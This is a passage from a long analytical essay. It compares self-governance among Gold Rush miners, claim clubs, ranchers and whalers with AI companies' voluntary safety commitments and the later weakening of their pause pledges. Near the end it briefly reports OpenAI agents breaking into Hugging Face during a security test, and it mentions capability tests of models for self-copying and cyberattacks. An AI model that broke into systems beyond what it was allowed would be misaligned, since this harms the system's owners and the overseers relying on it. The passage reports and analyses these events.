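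*The American Promise*, a Macmillan history textbook, calls the period "catastrophic" for Native Californians. Miners did not cause all of the suffering. *Up The Road*, a public radio programme from NSPR, points out that by 1849 disease had decimated the Native population and the mission system had weakened their ties to the land. But the camps could restrain a killer if they wanted to. Morriss, in FEE's *Miners, Vigilantes, and Cattlemen* (2007), writes that they punished theft and violence with banishment, flogging or death.

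Native people could expect little help from the new state either. None of the 48 delegates who wrote California's constitution in 1849 represented them, according to *California Without Law* (Goode and Caragozian, 2023). The delegates limited the vote to white male citizens.

### Foreign miners

Eight of the 52 early codes in Clay and Wright's study restricted foreign miners, but Americans also drove foreigners out without relying on a code. *The Chilean War* (Bibb, 2020) reports that in December 1849 a group of Americans marched to a Chilean settlement in Calaveras County with an order to leave by the 25th. Ramon Navarro, who had a camp in the area, recorded that about 100 Chileans refused to go. They had winter houses and supplies there, and the order came from a judge "that only Americans had chosen". The next day the Chileans threw out five Americans who had come to work in Chili Gulch,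 then barricaded themselves in. The Americans called for help from all over, until cold, heavy rain stopped both sides for a while.

Clay and Wright, in Cole and Ostrom's volume, note that Californians in the 1850s thought it a great advantage to have a Chilean in the party, so Chileans were not shut out for ignorance of mining. Their skill presumably made a camp full of Chileans unwelcome competition.

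In April 1850 California's legislature imposed a tax of $20 a month on every miner who was not a citizen. Sonora had attracted many French, German, Mexican and Chilean miners, and the City of Sonora's *Foreign Miners’ Tax Costly to Sonora* reports that most foreign miners left California or moved to more remote diggings. Merchants and newspaper editors objected. The American Social History Project's *A California Newspaper Deplores the Foreign Miner's Tax* explains that the merchants' customers included foreign miners, especially Mexicans, who could easily buy goods and take them home to their families.

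The legislature repealed the tax on 14 March 1851, when the departure of foreigners was costing Californian businesses money, but brought it back in May 1852. The new rate was $3 a month according to EBSCO's *Foreign Miner's Tax*, and $4 by 1853 according to a record at the California State Library. By then, Hanover College's *Documents on the Foreign Miners Tax* reports, collectors were concentrating on Chinese miners, who suffered all sorts of fraud and abuse. At $3 or $4 a month the tax probably drove away fewer customers, which may be why the legislature kept it.

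Morriss thinks that miners' law was no worse than the state law of the time and often better. He concedes that many camps barred Chinese miners, but points out that in many areas the Chinese organized their own camps and secured their property there, though they could not avoid the state's discriminatory taxes. If he is right, a man excluded from one district could still mine elsewhere. But a separate camp was safe only as long as stronger neighbours left it alone. The Chileans in Calaveras also had their own settlement, and the Americans ordered them off it. Morriss also separates the miners from the state too sharply, since many of the men at miners' meetings could vote for the legislature that passed the taxes.

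### Mud from the mines

Miners could also ruin people they had never met. In hydraulic mining, a crew piped water down from a height and fired it through a nozzle at a hillside. If the gravel was too hard, they first shattered it with gunpowder, sometimes 15 to 20 tons in a single blast. The water carried the loosened earth through sluices, which caught the gold, and the rest went into the nearest stream.

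According to the federal circuit court's opinion in *Woodruff v. North Bloomfield Gravel Mining Co* (1884), mining nozzles grew from no more than an inch across in 1855 to between four and nine inches by the time of the case. One eight-inch nozzle at the North Bloomfield mine discharged 185,000 cubic feet of water an hour, and the company often ran several day and night under electric lights.

The court found that mines along the Yuba River had washed out more than 100 million cubic yards of earth, and that about 700 million more remained. The first figure seems to cover only the years since 1876. Legal Planet's *The First Federal Environmental Law Decision* (2011) cites a total of 1.5 billion cubic yards of soil and rock ending up in nearby rivers.

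Before the mining, the lower Yuba ran between steep banks 15 to 20 feet high, with some of the best farms and orchards in the state on either side. Debris filled the channel to a depth of about 25 feet and then spread over the farms. It buried more than 15,000 acres, a strip twelve miles long and two miles wide. A former state senator named Teegarden owned 1,275 acres near the river and built three miles of levee to protect them. The levee failed, sand three to five feet deep covered all but 75 acres, and nobody compensated him.

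Marysville, where the Yuba joins the Feather River, began building levees in about 1868 and had to keep raising them as the riverbed rose. In 1875 a levee broke and the town flooded for the first time. By the 1880s the riverbed was several feet higher than the land outside the levees, and residents were paying yearly property taxes of 2 to 7 per cent of assessed value, much of it for levees.

### Why no miners' meeting stopped it

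Miners did have rules about dirt, such as Gold Mountain's penalty for throwing it on another man's claim. That rule protected a neighbour who could speak at the miners' meeting and might otherwise throw the dirt back, whereas a farmer fifty miles downstream could do neither.

Members accept rules among themselves because each gets something in return. A rule protecting outsiders requires members to give something up for people who have given up nothing in return, as an AI company does when it delays a release to run more tests. Clay and Wright's list of the most common provisions in the early mining codes includes none that protected people outside the district. The list could omit a rare clause, but it would probably include protections for farmers if many districts had tried them.

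The number of miners also discouraged restraint. The court heard that at least 10,000 miners were working on the Yuba and its tributaries in or before 1862, and one witness put the number at 30,000. If 10,000 men were dumping equal amounts, one who stopped would have reduced the debris by a hundredth of one per cent and lost his livelihood. Even a district that stopped all its members would have made little difference, because debris from the other districts would have kept coming. Nobody downstream could tell which miner the gravel came from, so no miner had to fear for his reputation.

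The mining companies provide the best counter-example. In about 1879 miners built an eight-mile levee on the south side of the Yuba to keep debris off the neighbouring farms. The companies that Woodruff later sued paid $68,000 of the roughly $85,000 cost. The North Bloomfield company also built a 50-foot dam to hold back its own debris. By then fewer companies controlled hydraulic mining, so each had more to lose from a court order and fewer others to share the cost with.

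These expenses benefited outsiders, but the farmers had already begun to sue. The judges asked whether the companies had built the levee "from pure benevolence" and thought it more likely that they feared the courts would stop their mining. The works did not last. The company never raised its dam, and once it filled up, debris passed over it. In June 1883 a reservoir dam belonging to one of the defendants gave way, and the flood broke the miners' levee in three places.

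### The farmers go to court

An early suit, *Keyes v. Little York*, began in January 1877. Keyes won at trial, but the state supreme court reversed the decision in 1879 because he had jointly sued companies that worked their mines separately. Suing them one at a time would have been useless, since nobody could trace a particular injury to a particular mine.

In September 1879 the city of Marysville sued, and a county judge named Keyser granted a preliminary injunction. The North Bloomfield company and others then had him removed from the case because he owned two lots beside the Feather River. They argued that their own debris had filled the river next to his land, which gave him an interest in the outcome.

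Edwards Woodruff owned a half share in a block of stores in Marysville and two farms, 125 acres of which lay under mining debris. The judges remarked that he would have lost less by letting the mines destroy all his property than by fighting them alone. He didn't have to fight alone, because residents of four or five valley counties had formed an anti-debris association, which paid for the case. The association chose him as plaintiff, and since he lived outside California, it could sue in federal court. A miners' association paid for the defence. In an April 1883 ruling in *Woodruff*, the federal court let him sue all the mining companies together.

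The companies argued, among other things, that California and Congress had recognized miners' customs and therefore authorized the dumping. Judge Lorenzo Sawyer replied that the laws of 1851, 1866 and 1872 recognized customs that settled miners' rights "as between themselves". He added that a custom of burying other people's farms would be void even if it existed. The 1866 act also gave outsiders some protection by making anyone who damaged a settler's holding liable for the harm.

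The companies also asked to keep mining while they built a larger dam, 150 feet high and standing on 60 feet of loose debris. Engineers disagreed about whether it would be safe, and the state's own dams had already failed. Sawyer refused to make the people below depend on it. Judge Matthew Deady agreed, writing that the companies should not try the experiment at Woodruff's expense. The mines impressed both judges, who worried about the capital invested in them, but Sawyer held that the court could not weigh the companies' losses against Woodruff's rights.

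On 7 January 1884, seven years after Keyes sued, the court granted a perpetual injunction that barred the companies from discharging boulders, gravel, sand, clay or other waste into the Yuba or its tributaries. They could ask the court to modify the order if they first put a safe and effective remedy in place. Hydraulic mining remained legal for any company that could keep its debris out of the rivers.

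That June the North Bloomfield company started digging tunnels and used a water cannon to clear earth that fell near the entrance. It claimed that this was "drift mining" and that the injunction did not cover it. In *In re North Bloomfield Gravel Min. Co* (1886), Sawyer found the company in contempt, because the injunction covered waste in the river however it got there. He fined the company $1,500 and gave the money to Woodruff's side to cover part of their cost of proving the violation.

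## What decided whether frontier norms held?

The farmers along the Yuba had to go to court because the miners upstream gained nothing by sparing them. Among themselves, miners, squatters and cattlemen kept many of their rules without a court. The best-known general explanations of this kind of order come from the economist Harold Demsetz, the law professor Robert Ellickson and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. All three worked mainly from other cases, so the frontier is a reasonable test of their ideas.

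The answer depends on what "held" means. The mining codes kept most Americans from fighting each other, but they left those miners' claims insecure and did not protect a Chilean whose neighbours wanted him gone. The Omaha club made its members' land fairly secure by threatening to drown other people. For the most part, the theories explain only why people keep a rule they could profit by breaking, and a rule can hold in that sense and still be unjust.

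### When property is worth the trouble

Demsetz argued in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (1967) that people create property rights once the gains outweigh the effort of agreeing on the rights and policing them. His main example comes from the Native hunters of the forests around Quebec. Before the fur trade, they hunted mostly for food. A hunter who took too many animals left fewer for everyone else, but the harm was too small to be worth preventing. A Jesuit who spent the winter of 1633–34 with them did not mention private land.

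European demand for furs raised the value of the animals and the damage from overhunting. By 1723 hunters were marking their hunting grounds by cutting their crests into trees, and by mid-century the grounds were fairly stable. A starving man could still kill and eat another's beaver if he left the fur and the tail, so the owner's right was strongest over the part traders would buy.

Demsetz contrasts these forests with the southwestern plains, where Native hunters did not divide the land. The plains had no animal of comparable commercial value before Europeans brought cattle, and grazing animals wander so far that keeping them on one man's land would have cost too much. The cattlemen later had the same difficulty confining a much more valuable animal.

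Demsetz's theory fits the timing of frontier rules quite well. Miners divided the ground when the crowds of 1849 made it scarce, and Umbeck's threshold for exclusive claims is a version of Demsetz's argument. Iowa's squatters organized when the government announced a sale in which they could lose their farms. But the theory is much less useful for predicting who will get the property. In Wyoming, the big ranchers' range rights collapsed just as land was becoming more valuable and fences cheaper. Private property did spread across the range, as Demsetz would expect, but much of it belonged to homesteaders.

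His account of bargaining explains part of the ranchers' trouble. Suppose a farmer pays a man to stop damming a stream on land that anyone may use. The man can't promise that nobody else will dam it. A cattleman who bought off one settler had no protection against the next, and some people filed claims on ranges in order to be bought off.

### Neighbours who will meet again

*A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms* (Ellickson, 1989) studies whalers, who often disputed the ownership of a whale that one ship had harpooned and another had killed. A whale could be worth $2,000 or $3,000, several times an American family's annual income. No trade association made the whalers' rules, and American courts heard almost no ownership disputes for more than a century.

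The rules varied from one whaling ground to another, and Ellickson thinks whalers may have chosen the rule that suited the most valuable whale in each. Off Greenland, whalers hunted the slow right whale, and a ship owned its catch as long as a line connected the two. Sperm whales were stronger and often broke the line or forced the crew to cut it. Where whalers mainly hunted sperm whales, a whale usually belonged to the first ship to harpoon it, if the crew kept chasing it. Both rules rewarded the hardest part of the hunt and were fairly easy to apply.

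Ellickson hypothesizes that a close-knit group tends to develop rules for everyday problems that maximize its members' combined wealth, after subtracting losses from disputes. He calls a group "close-knit" if its members' continuing relationships give each of them enough power and information to discipline the others. The whalers qualified even though they hunted in every ocean, because they sailed from a few small ports and visited each other at sea to exchange news and letters.

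The claim clubs match this description well, at least where members lived on their land, but the gold camps do not. Ellickson cites Umbeck's study of the camps as perhaps the classic account of property rights emerging without much government, yet the miners were mostly strangers who moved on within weeks or months. Madison (2024), in *Knowledge Commons Past, Present, and Future*, argues that rules based on shared norms can thrive outside small, homogeneous communities, and gives Wikipedia as an example of a successful shared enterprise. The mining rules may have survived among strangers because they required little of them. Nobody had to defend an absent man's claim, and a miner could take idle ground without breaking a rule.

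Wyoming's big ranchers were close-knit, but they still overgrazed the range they all depended on. The whalers Ellickson studied also depleted one fishery after another. He suggests that quotas were too complicated for informal norms, and that a formal trade association or a legal system would probably have done better. But the Wyoming ranchers had a formal association, and it did not control the size of their herds. Another of his explanations fits the ranchers better. New England's whalers had good reason to catch the whales first if they expected competitors from elsewhere, and a rancher who could not keep new herds off his grass had a similar reason to fill the range himself.

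*Law, Economics, and Inefficient Norms* challenges the hypothesis, arguing that close-knit groups are likely to have inefficient norms under many plausible conditions. Overgrazing on the range supports that view. Ellickson also concedes that rules that enrich a group may harm outsiders more than they benefit its members.

The whalers' system eventually weakened. All five reported American cases about the ownership of whales at sea came from the Sea of Okhotsk, north of Japan. The four with a known date of capture involved whales caught between 1852 and 1862, when the industry was beginning to decline. In two of the cases, both parties sailed from New Bedford, the centre of American whaling. Ellickson suspects that these men saw themselves nearing their "last periods of play" and had less to lose by cheating. He also suggests that the whales in that sea may have suited a different rule.

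### What a cheat has to lose

A simple repeated game shows how much a member's incentive to keep the rules depends on the future. Suppose he can gain g by breaking a rule once. The others have a chance q of catching him. If they do, they stop respecting his claim or helping him, and he loses L in every later period. His discount factor, d, is what a dollar in the next period is worth to him today. It is lower if he is impatient or may leave before then.

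The first period's loss is worth Ld to him today, the second's is worth Ld², and so on. These add up to Ld/(1 − d). He does best to keep the rule when

g ≤ qL × d/(1 − d).

If g and L are both 2 and the others are certain to catch him, d must be at least 0.5. If the chance of catching him is only one in four, d must be at least 0.8. If he has found a neighbour's rich strike, so that g is 18, d must be at least 0.9 even if he is certain to be caught.

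Frontier conditions could push d well below these levels. At the forty per cent interest that Nebraska squatters reportedly paid, a dollar due in a year was worth about 71 cents. With a period of one year, a squatter who borrowed at that rate would keep the rule in the first example but break it in the second. A miner with one chance in five of leaving the camp before the next period would have a d of at most 0.8, which is too low to protect the rich strike. A man leaving tomorrow has a d of zero, so he would break the rule for any gain.

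The figures are only illustrative, since no historian has measured these quantities for a claim club or a mining camp. In the game, the others always punish a cheat, although doing so takes time and may be dangerous. People are also usually less calculating than the game's players. Ostrom notes that in experiments where people decide only once whether to contribute to a common fund, and so have no later dealings to consider, they still give on average 40 to 60 per cent of the amount that would be best for the group.

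### Rules that last

Ostrom studied fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems that people had managed jointly, some of them for centuries. In her chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), she recalls spending weeks looking for specific rules that the successful systems shared. She thought she was "a dope" for not finding any. She then looked for more general features and settled on eight:

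- clear boundaries around the resource and the group entitled to use it
- benefits in proportion to what each user contributes
- a say in changing the rules for most of the people they affect
- monitors who are users themselves or answer to the users
- penalties that start small and rise
- quick, cheap ways to settle disputes locally
- a government that at least accepts the users' right to organize
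- for large systems, several layers of organization

The small first penalty puzzled Ostrom because it was often too low to make cheating unprofitable. She concluded that it worked mainly by showing the offender that someone had noticed and everyone else that someone was watching. Many people will follow a burdensome rule as long as they believe most others are following it, so catching cheats matters even when the punishment is trivial.

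Ostrom reports that a graduate student, Michael Cox, coded 33 studies by other scholars that tested her principles. He rated 24 of them as moderately or highly supportive and one as strongly negative. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-Based Natural Resource Management* (2010) analysed 91 studies and also found the principles well supported.

Wyoming does worst by these standards. Small ranchers had no say in the association's rules, although some of the mavericks sold to pay for its detectives must have been theirs. The association could also end a cowboy's career by blacklisting him the first time he bought a cow. The range's vague boundaries were probably less of a problem. Ostrom cites African herders whose pastures overlap but who have settled which group has priority in each area.

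She also separates the right to keep others out from the right to sell. In the irrigation systems she discusses, users who could exclude others but could not sell managed well over the long run. The cattlemen, by contrast, could sell a range right but could not lawfully keep anyone off the land.

The mining districts do better by Ostrom's criteria, because they held open meetings and, from 1851, California's courts recognized them. Talking face to face may also have helped. In laboratory experiments, people used up a shared resource when they decided anonymously and could not communicate, but not when they could meet. The claim clubs are harder to judge, because Ostrom was explaining why institutions last, and a club needed to last only until its members had bought their land.

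### The conditions side by side

An asterisk marks an entry for which the evidence is thin.

| Condition | Claim clubs | Mining districts | Wyoming range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated dealings | Yes, until the land sale | Weak, because miners kept moving | Strong among big ranchers until the losses of 1886–87 |
| Cheap detection | Easy to spot a new cabin, harder to spot a false registration* | Easy to see an idle claim, harder to spot an invented partner | Poor, because cattle wandered and owners guessed at their numbers |
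| Usable sanction | Expulsion, eviction and violence* | Loss of the claim to a jumper | Blacklist, exclusion from the roundup and seizure of cattle |
| Control of entry | Open to most settlers, with force against those who stayed out | Little over Americans, who could join and vote*, but often harsh towards foreigners | Strict over membership, weak over land |
| Size of the prize | A farm or two | Usually small, occasionally a fortune | Large* |
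| Rival legal claim | Auction bidders and preemptors | Few, apart from Native nations and holders of land grants | Homesteaders |
| Prospect of ratification | Good for up to 160 acres | Good in California from 1851 | Poor |

Evidence about how the claim clubs punished people is thin because their records mention few punishments. The Palimpsest, an Iowa history magazine, describes one club that confronted a settler named Crawford and had another man whipped for claim jumping, and it found no other punishments on record. Threats may usually have been enough, or the secretary may have preferred not to write punishments down. For the mining districts, Clay and Wright warn in Cole and Ostrom's volume that nobody can now reconstruct the internal politics of the early meetings. The price evidence for Wyoming ranges comes from a boom.

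Legal conditions match the outcomes better than the strength of sanctions does. The Wyoming association could take a man's job and his cattle, but its system still ended in a small war. Its ranchers faced rivals whom Congress favoured and had little hope of getting the range for themselves. Squatters and miners could reasonably expect the law to recognise their claims eventually, and the mining districts' rules became part of federal law even though the districts had fewer ways to punish people.

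### Three ways to fail

Frontier rules could fail because members cheated. Wyoming's agreements to share out mavericks (unbranded cattle) began to break down as the range filled up, and some miners registered partners who did not exist. The repeated-game model applies most directly to this kind of failure, which should be less common when monitoring is better or members expect to deal with each other for longer.

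Rules could also fail because newcomers refused to accept them. Busey and Carr had never joined the Fort Dodge club, so it could not threaten them with expulsion. In the game's terms, L was close to zero for them unless the club used force. This may be why clubs that settled their members' quarrels by arbitration could be so brutal to strangers. HistoryNet describes most clubs as open to any squatter or actual settler, which gave newcomers something to lose, but joining did little for a man who wanted land that a member already claimed. The miners handled this problem better, at least among Americans, by letting latecomers vote and limiting what the first arrivals could keep.

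Finally, the state could side with people who defied a club. Crawford and Carr both defied one. Crawford came to terms when the club's members arrived in force, and his later court case failed. At Fort Dodge the land office and the courts sided with the newcomers, and the club collapsed. The records don't show why Crawford's case failed, but official support probably explains much of the difference between the two outcomes. Ostrom points out that groups without official recognition find it hard to overrule a minority, because anyone who loses a vote can appeal to the authorities.

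Even successful clubs eventually needed the state. Murtazashvili argues in *The Distributive Politics of Squatters’ Rights* that they often displaced it while they divided the land, but only the government could give their members legal title. Cai, Murtazashvili and Murtazashvili (2019), in *The politics of land property rights*, argue that a state may protect everyone's property, protect only that of powerful groups, or be unable to protect any. In their view, the outcome depends on political stability, the government's administrative capacity, the limits on its leaders, and how inclusive its institutions are. A frontier group had little control over these conditions.

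The three failures often came together. In Wyoming, members overstocked the range, small ranchers organized a roundup of their own, and Congress outlawed the fences and exclusive claims that might have kept other herds out. It is hard to say which of these would have ruined the system on its own.

### Three cases and a partial record

Three regimes are too few to show which conditions mattered. Even if each of the seven conditions were either present or absent, there would be 128 possible combinations, and the three regimes cover at most three of them. The conditions also influenced each other. For example, the large number of squatters made it dangerous to bid against them, and was also part of the reason they could hope for ratification.

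Changes within one regime are more informative. The Wyoming association had much the same purpose in 1884 and 1891, but in between it lost its detectives, the Maverick Law and about half its members. Even there, several things changed at once. Ellickson could compare whaling grounds with different rules, but he still warned that an explanation made after the event may be too neat. He thought he could use his theory to rule out some bad rules confidently in advance, but might not be able to predict the exact rule whalers would choose.

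The surviving records are also a biased sample. Most mining codes are lost, and few of Iowa's claim clubs left registers. A camp that fell apart quickly probably never wrote a code, so the record is likely to make frontier groups look more orderly than they were. It also contains more about what they resolved to do than about what they expected to happen. Clubs defiantly resolved to protect their members at the land sales, but *History of Public Land Law Development* reports that when settlers saw how many capitalists had come to Iowa's early sales, they feared that the clubs might not be able to protect them. Many could not afford to buy their claims anyway.

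## What have AI companies promised, and have they kept their promises?

Historians know more about what frontier groups resolved to do than about what they did, and the record of AI companies has the same weakness. Since 2023 the companies have published many safety promises, but outsiders mostly depend on the companies for evidence that the promises were kept. The failures outsiders can prove are therefore mostly in what the companies published or failed to publish. Some never published a promised safety plan, and others rewrote their plans to weaken the promise that might have burdened them most.

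### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 President Biden's administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, among them IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, and Apple followed in July 2024. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the companies promised to:

- hire insiders and outsiders to attack their models in search of weaknesses, a practice known as red-teaming
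- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a model
- reward people who find and report flaws
- help users recognize AI-generated sound and images
- publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how people should use them
- study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
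- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

The companies intended to keep these commitments "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody undid the commitments (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). Congress has passed no equivalent law, so the commitments presumably still stand, although some states have since passed their own laws.

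The wording left companies a lot of room. Promises about particular models applied only to those "more powerful than the current industry frontier". If "current" meant at the time of release, these promises did not cover a model slightly weaker than a rival's best. The September version closed this loophole by comparing each new model with the company's own most advanced one. Other promises were vague. Companies said they would "work toward" sharing information and "commit generally" to empowering their safety teams, and it is hard to say what would count as breaking either promise.

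### What the companies could show

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. The red-teaming promise, for example, became three questions about whether a company tested its models internally, whether it brought in outsiders, and whether the tests covered the listed risks. The researchers then searched, partly with an AI search tool, for documents that each of the 16 companies had published by 31 December 2024. They did not count leaks or news reports. A company earned a point for each question if its documents showed that the answer was yes.

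The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent (25 of the 30 points), and Apple scored lowest, with 13 per cent. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, so it had less time to produce evidence. The top six companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, each with at least 60 per cent. They were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which companies share information about risks.

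Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17 per cent. The 16 companies could have earned 48 points between them on the three questions, but they earned about eight. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all of those points, and the other 11 companies scored zero.

That result probably doesn't mean that eleven companies left their models unguarded. Weights can be a developer's most valuable property, and the companies committed to protecting them about as well as their other trade secrets. A company has strong reason to do this and some reason not to describe its defences in public. Some signers also develop few models of their own, so the promise hardly applied to them.

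Wang and colleagues acknowledge the general problem. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven in private and still score badly. A company could also score well without keeping its promises, because nobody checked that companies did what their documents described. Nor can the scores show that the commitments changed what companies did, since AI companies would have tested their models and hired safety researchers anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, six months after making a promise, what they did to keep it and what they would not have done otherwise. Without such reports, the 53 per cent is better evidence of how much companies disclosed than of how much they did.

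### A promise to stop

Leading developers made a more demanding promise at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments agreed to publish a safety framework naming the thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable and explaining how it would keep its models below them. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the model below those thresholds, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

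A few companies already had such frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the nonprofit evaluator METR, describes three early ones. Each company planned to test its models for dangerous abilities during training, before release and after release. It would add safeguards as those abilities grew, and halt development and deployment if the safeguards weren't good enough.

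In outline, OpenAI's current framework defines a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. If a model's abilities reach the level OpenAI calls High, the company must add protections against misuse and theft. At the Critical level, it must also have safeguards in place while still developing the model, and the possible responses include halting development. Most of these thresholds are descriptions rather than numbers, so OpenAI has to judge for itself whether a model has crossed one.

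By November 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks but had been uneven in carrying them out, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), a review by independent experts. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling and five co-authors, 2025) graded the twelve on 65 criteria. It calculated that a company could score 51 per cent, almost three times the median, by adopting the best practice among its peers on every criterion.

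The Future of Life Institute has a newer count, but it covers only nine leading companies, seven of which had signed the Seoul commitments. By June 2026, two years after the summit, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had published frameworks, but Mistral of France and Z.ai of China had not. Their failure to publish is the clearest broken promise in the record, because anyone can check it.

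The other two companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, never signed at Seoul, but they made promises in China. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments in December 2024, including a pledge to assess models before releasing them. Another five companies signed an updated version in July 2025. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but it has not published the results.

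### The July 2026 study

On 7 July 2026 the public radio programme Here & Now covered the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, which found that AI companies had weakened their safety commitments (WBUR, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds*, 2026).

The institute gathered public evidence on the nine companies up to 3 June and sent them a survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

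The headline was based on the institute's conclusion that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally" as their models approached danger thresholds. The table lists the reviewers' main criticism of each published framework on this point.

| Company | Date of latest framework | Grade for safety frameworks | Criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 29 April 2026 | B− | Only considers a pause, depending on what competitors do |
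| OpenAI | 15 April 2025 | C+ | Can change its requirements in response to competitors |
| Google DeepMind | 17 April 2026 | C | Has in effect dropped its earlier pause commitments |
| Meta | 7 April 2026 | C− | Has weakened its pause commitments |
| xAI | 20 August 2025 | D | Has no procedure linking thresholds to release decisions |

The grades depend heavily on who awarded them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalizes companies that publish their models' weights, because their customers add safety controls themselves. The institute concedes that it had to assume the companies' official reports were true. The finding about pauses is more reliable than the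 grades because it rests mainly on comparing old and new documents, which a sceptic could repeat.

The study also found a gap in testing before internal use, which the 2023 promises did not cover. Companies had agreed to red-team major public releases, but a model can do damage inside a company before its release. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished their tests only "after some period of broad internal use". No other company disclosed how its outside testing related to its internal use. The institute concluded that the period of internal use had gone largely unassessed, and recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks before its staff start using a model widely.

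### How the promise to stop became conditional

OpenAI revised its framework on 15 April 2025. The revised framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a risky model without comparable ones. By the institute's account, an adjustment must not increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's.

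The reasoning behind such a clause is that a safeguard prevents little harm if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. A model's marginal risk is the harm it adds to what is already possible. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, accepts that measuring marginal risk is often appropriate. It also finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate in their frameworks that they consider competitors' models when measuring it.

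Small increases in risk can still add up, even if every company keeps to its rule. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each company allows itself to release a model at most 5 per cent riskier than the riskiest one on the market. After ten successive releases at that limit, the riskiest model is about 63 per cent riskier than at the start (1.05 to the power of 10 is about 1.63). OpenAI's three conditions would prevent it from leading this process, but it could still lower its safeguards part of the way towards a careless rival's.

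Anthropic went further in February 2026, with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had previously committed to pause if it could not make a model safe enough. According to the institute, Anthropic replaced binding promises with "recommendations for industry-wide safety" and said it did not commit to following them unilaterally. One recommendation is that developers make a strong argument that their models won't make individuals or small groups much more likely to cause a catastrophe. For known kinds of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic itself commits only to maintaining or improving its existing protections.

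In return, Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review. If a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the directors, must all approve it. These measures should make the company's reasoning easier to inspect, but they don't oblige the company to stop.

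The institute reports that some of the four companies justified their changes by pointing to competitors. This is a serious argument, because if one company pauses and the others don't, the public may end up with equally dangerous models from less careful developers. But this was just as true when the companies first promised to pause. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay that quotes them, explains their reasoning that investors and suppliers of computing power, who fund training runs costing billions of dollars, won't tolerate promises that reduce their returns.

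Events have only partly confirmed the prediction. No company on the institute's list has withdrawn its framework, and several frameworks have become fuller as American and European legal deadlines have approached. The companies loosened mainly the promise to stop, which could have meant giving up a generation of models. They kept, and often expanded, the requirements for testing and paperwork.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three made their support conditional on well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time and on terms that others could verify. No company offered to go first, or said what should trigger a pause and who should decide when it was over.

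### Promises kept at a cost

The best example of a company giving up money to keep its word is Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it forfeited the contract. It could have kept the money by dropping its limits, so its refusal is good evidence that it took them seriously.

The episode gives less reassurance that the limits work. The institute reports that journalists later asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. If he did not know how the system was used, he could not have checked that himself. The limits Anthropic defended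 were also already looser than its old rules, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military work between 2024 and 2026.

Anthropic may also have given up revenue by holding back Mythos, a model that found thousands of unknown software flaws and could write working attacks for under $50 a run. The public had to wait until June 2026 for Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, and within days the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it. The frameworks are meant to restrict dangerous models, but a company in Anthropic's position would also have worried about lawsuits and government action, so the delay doesn't show that Anthropic held Mythos back because of its framework.

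Companies have more often kept promises that required little sacrifice. In 2025 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed through the Frontier Model Forum to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new abilities, much as they had promised the White House. The Forum announced in February 2026 that its members had shared such information, but did not reveal who had shared what. Each company benefits from hearing about attacks on the others, so it has a reason to keep this promise even if nobody checks.

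### A "morally binding" agreement

By September 2026, pressure for new promises had grown. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored concerns its staff raised months earlier about the security of its models.

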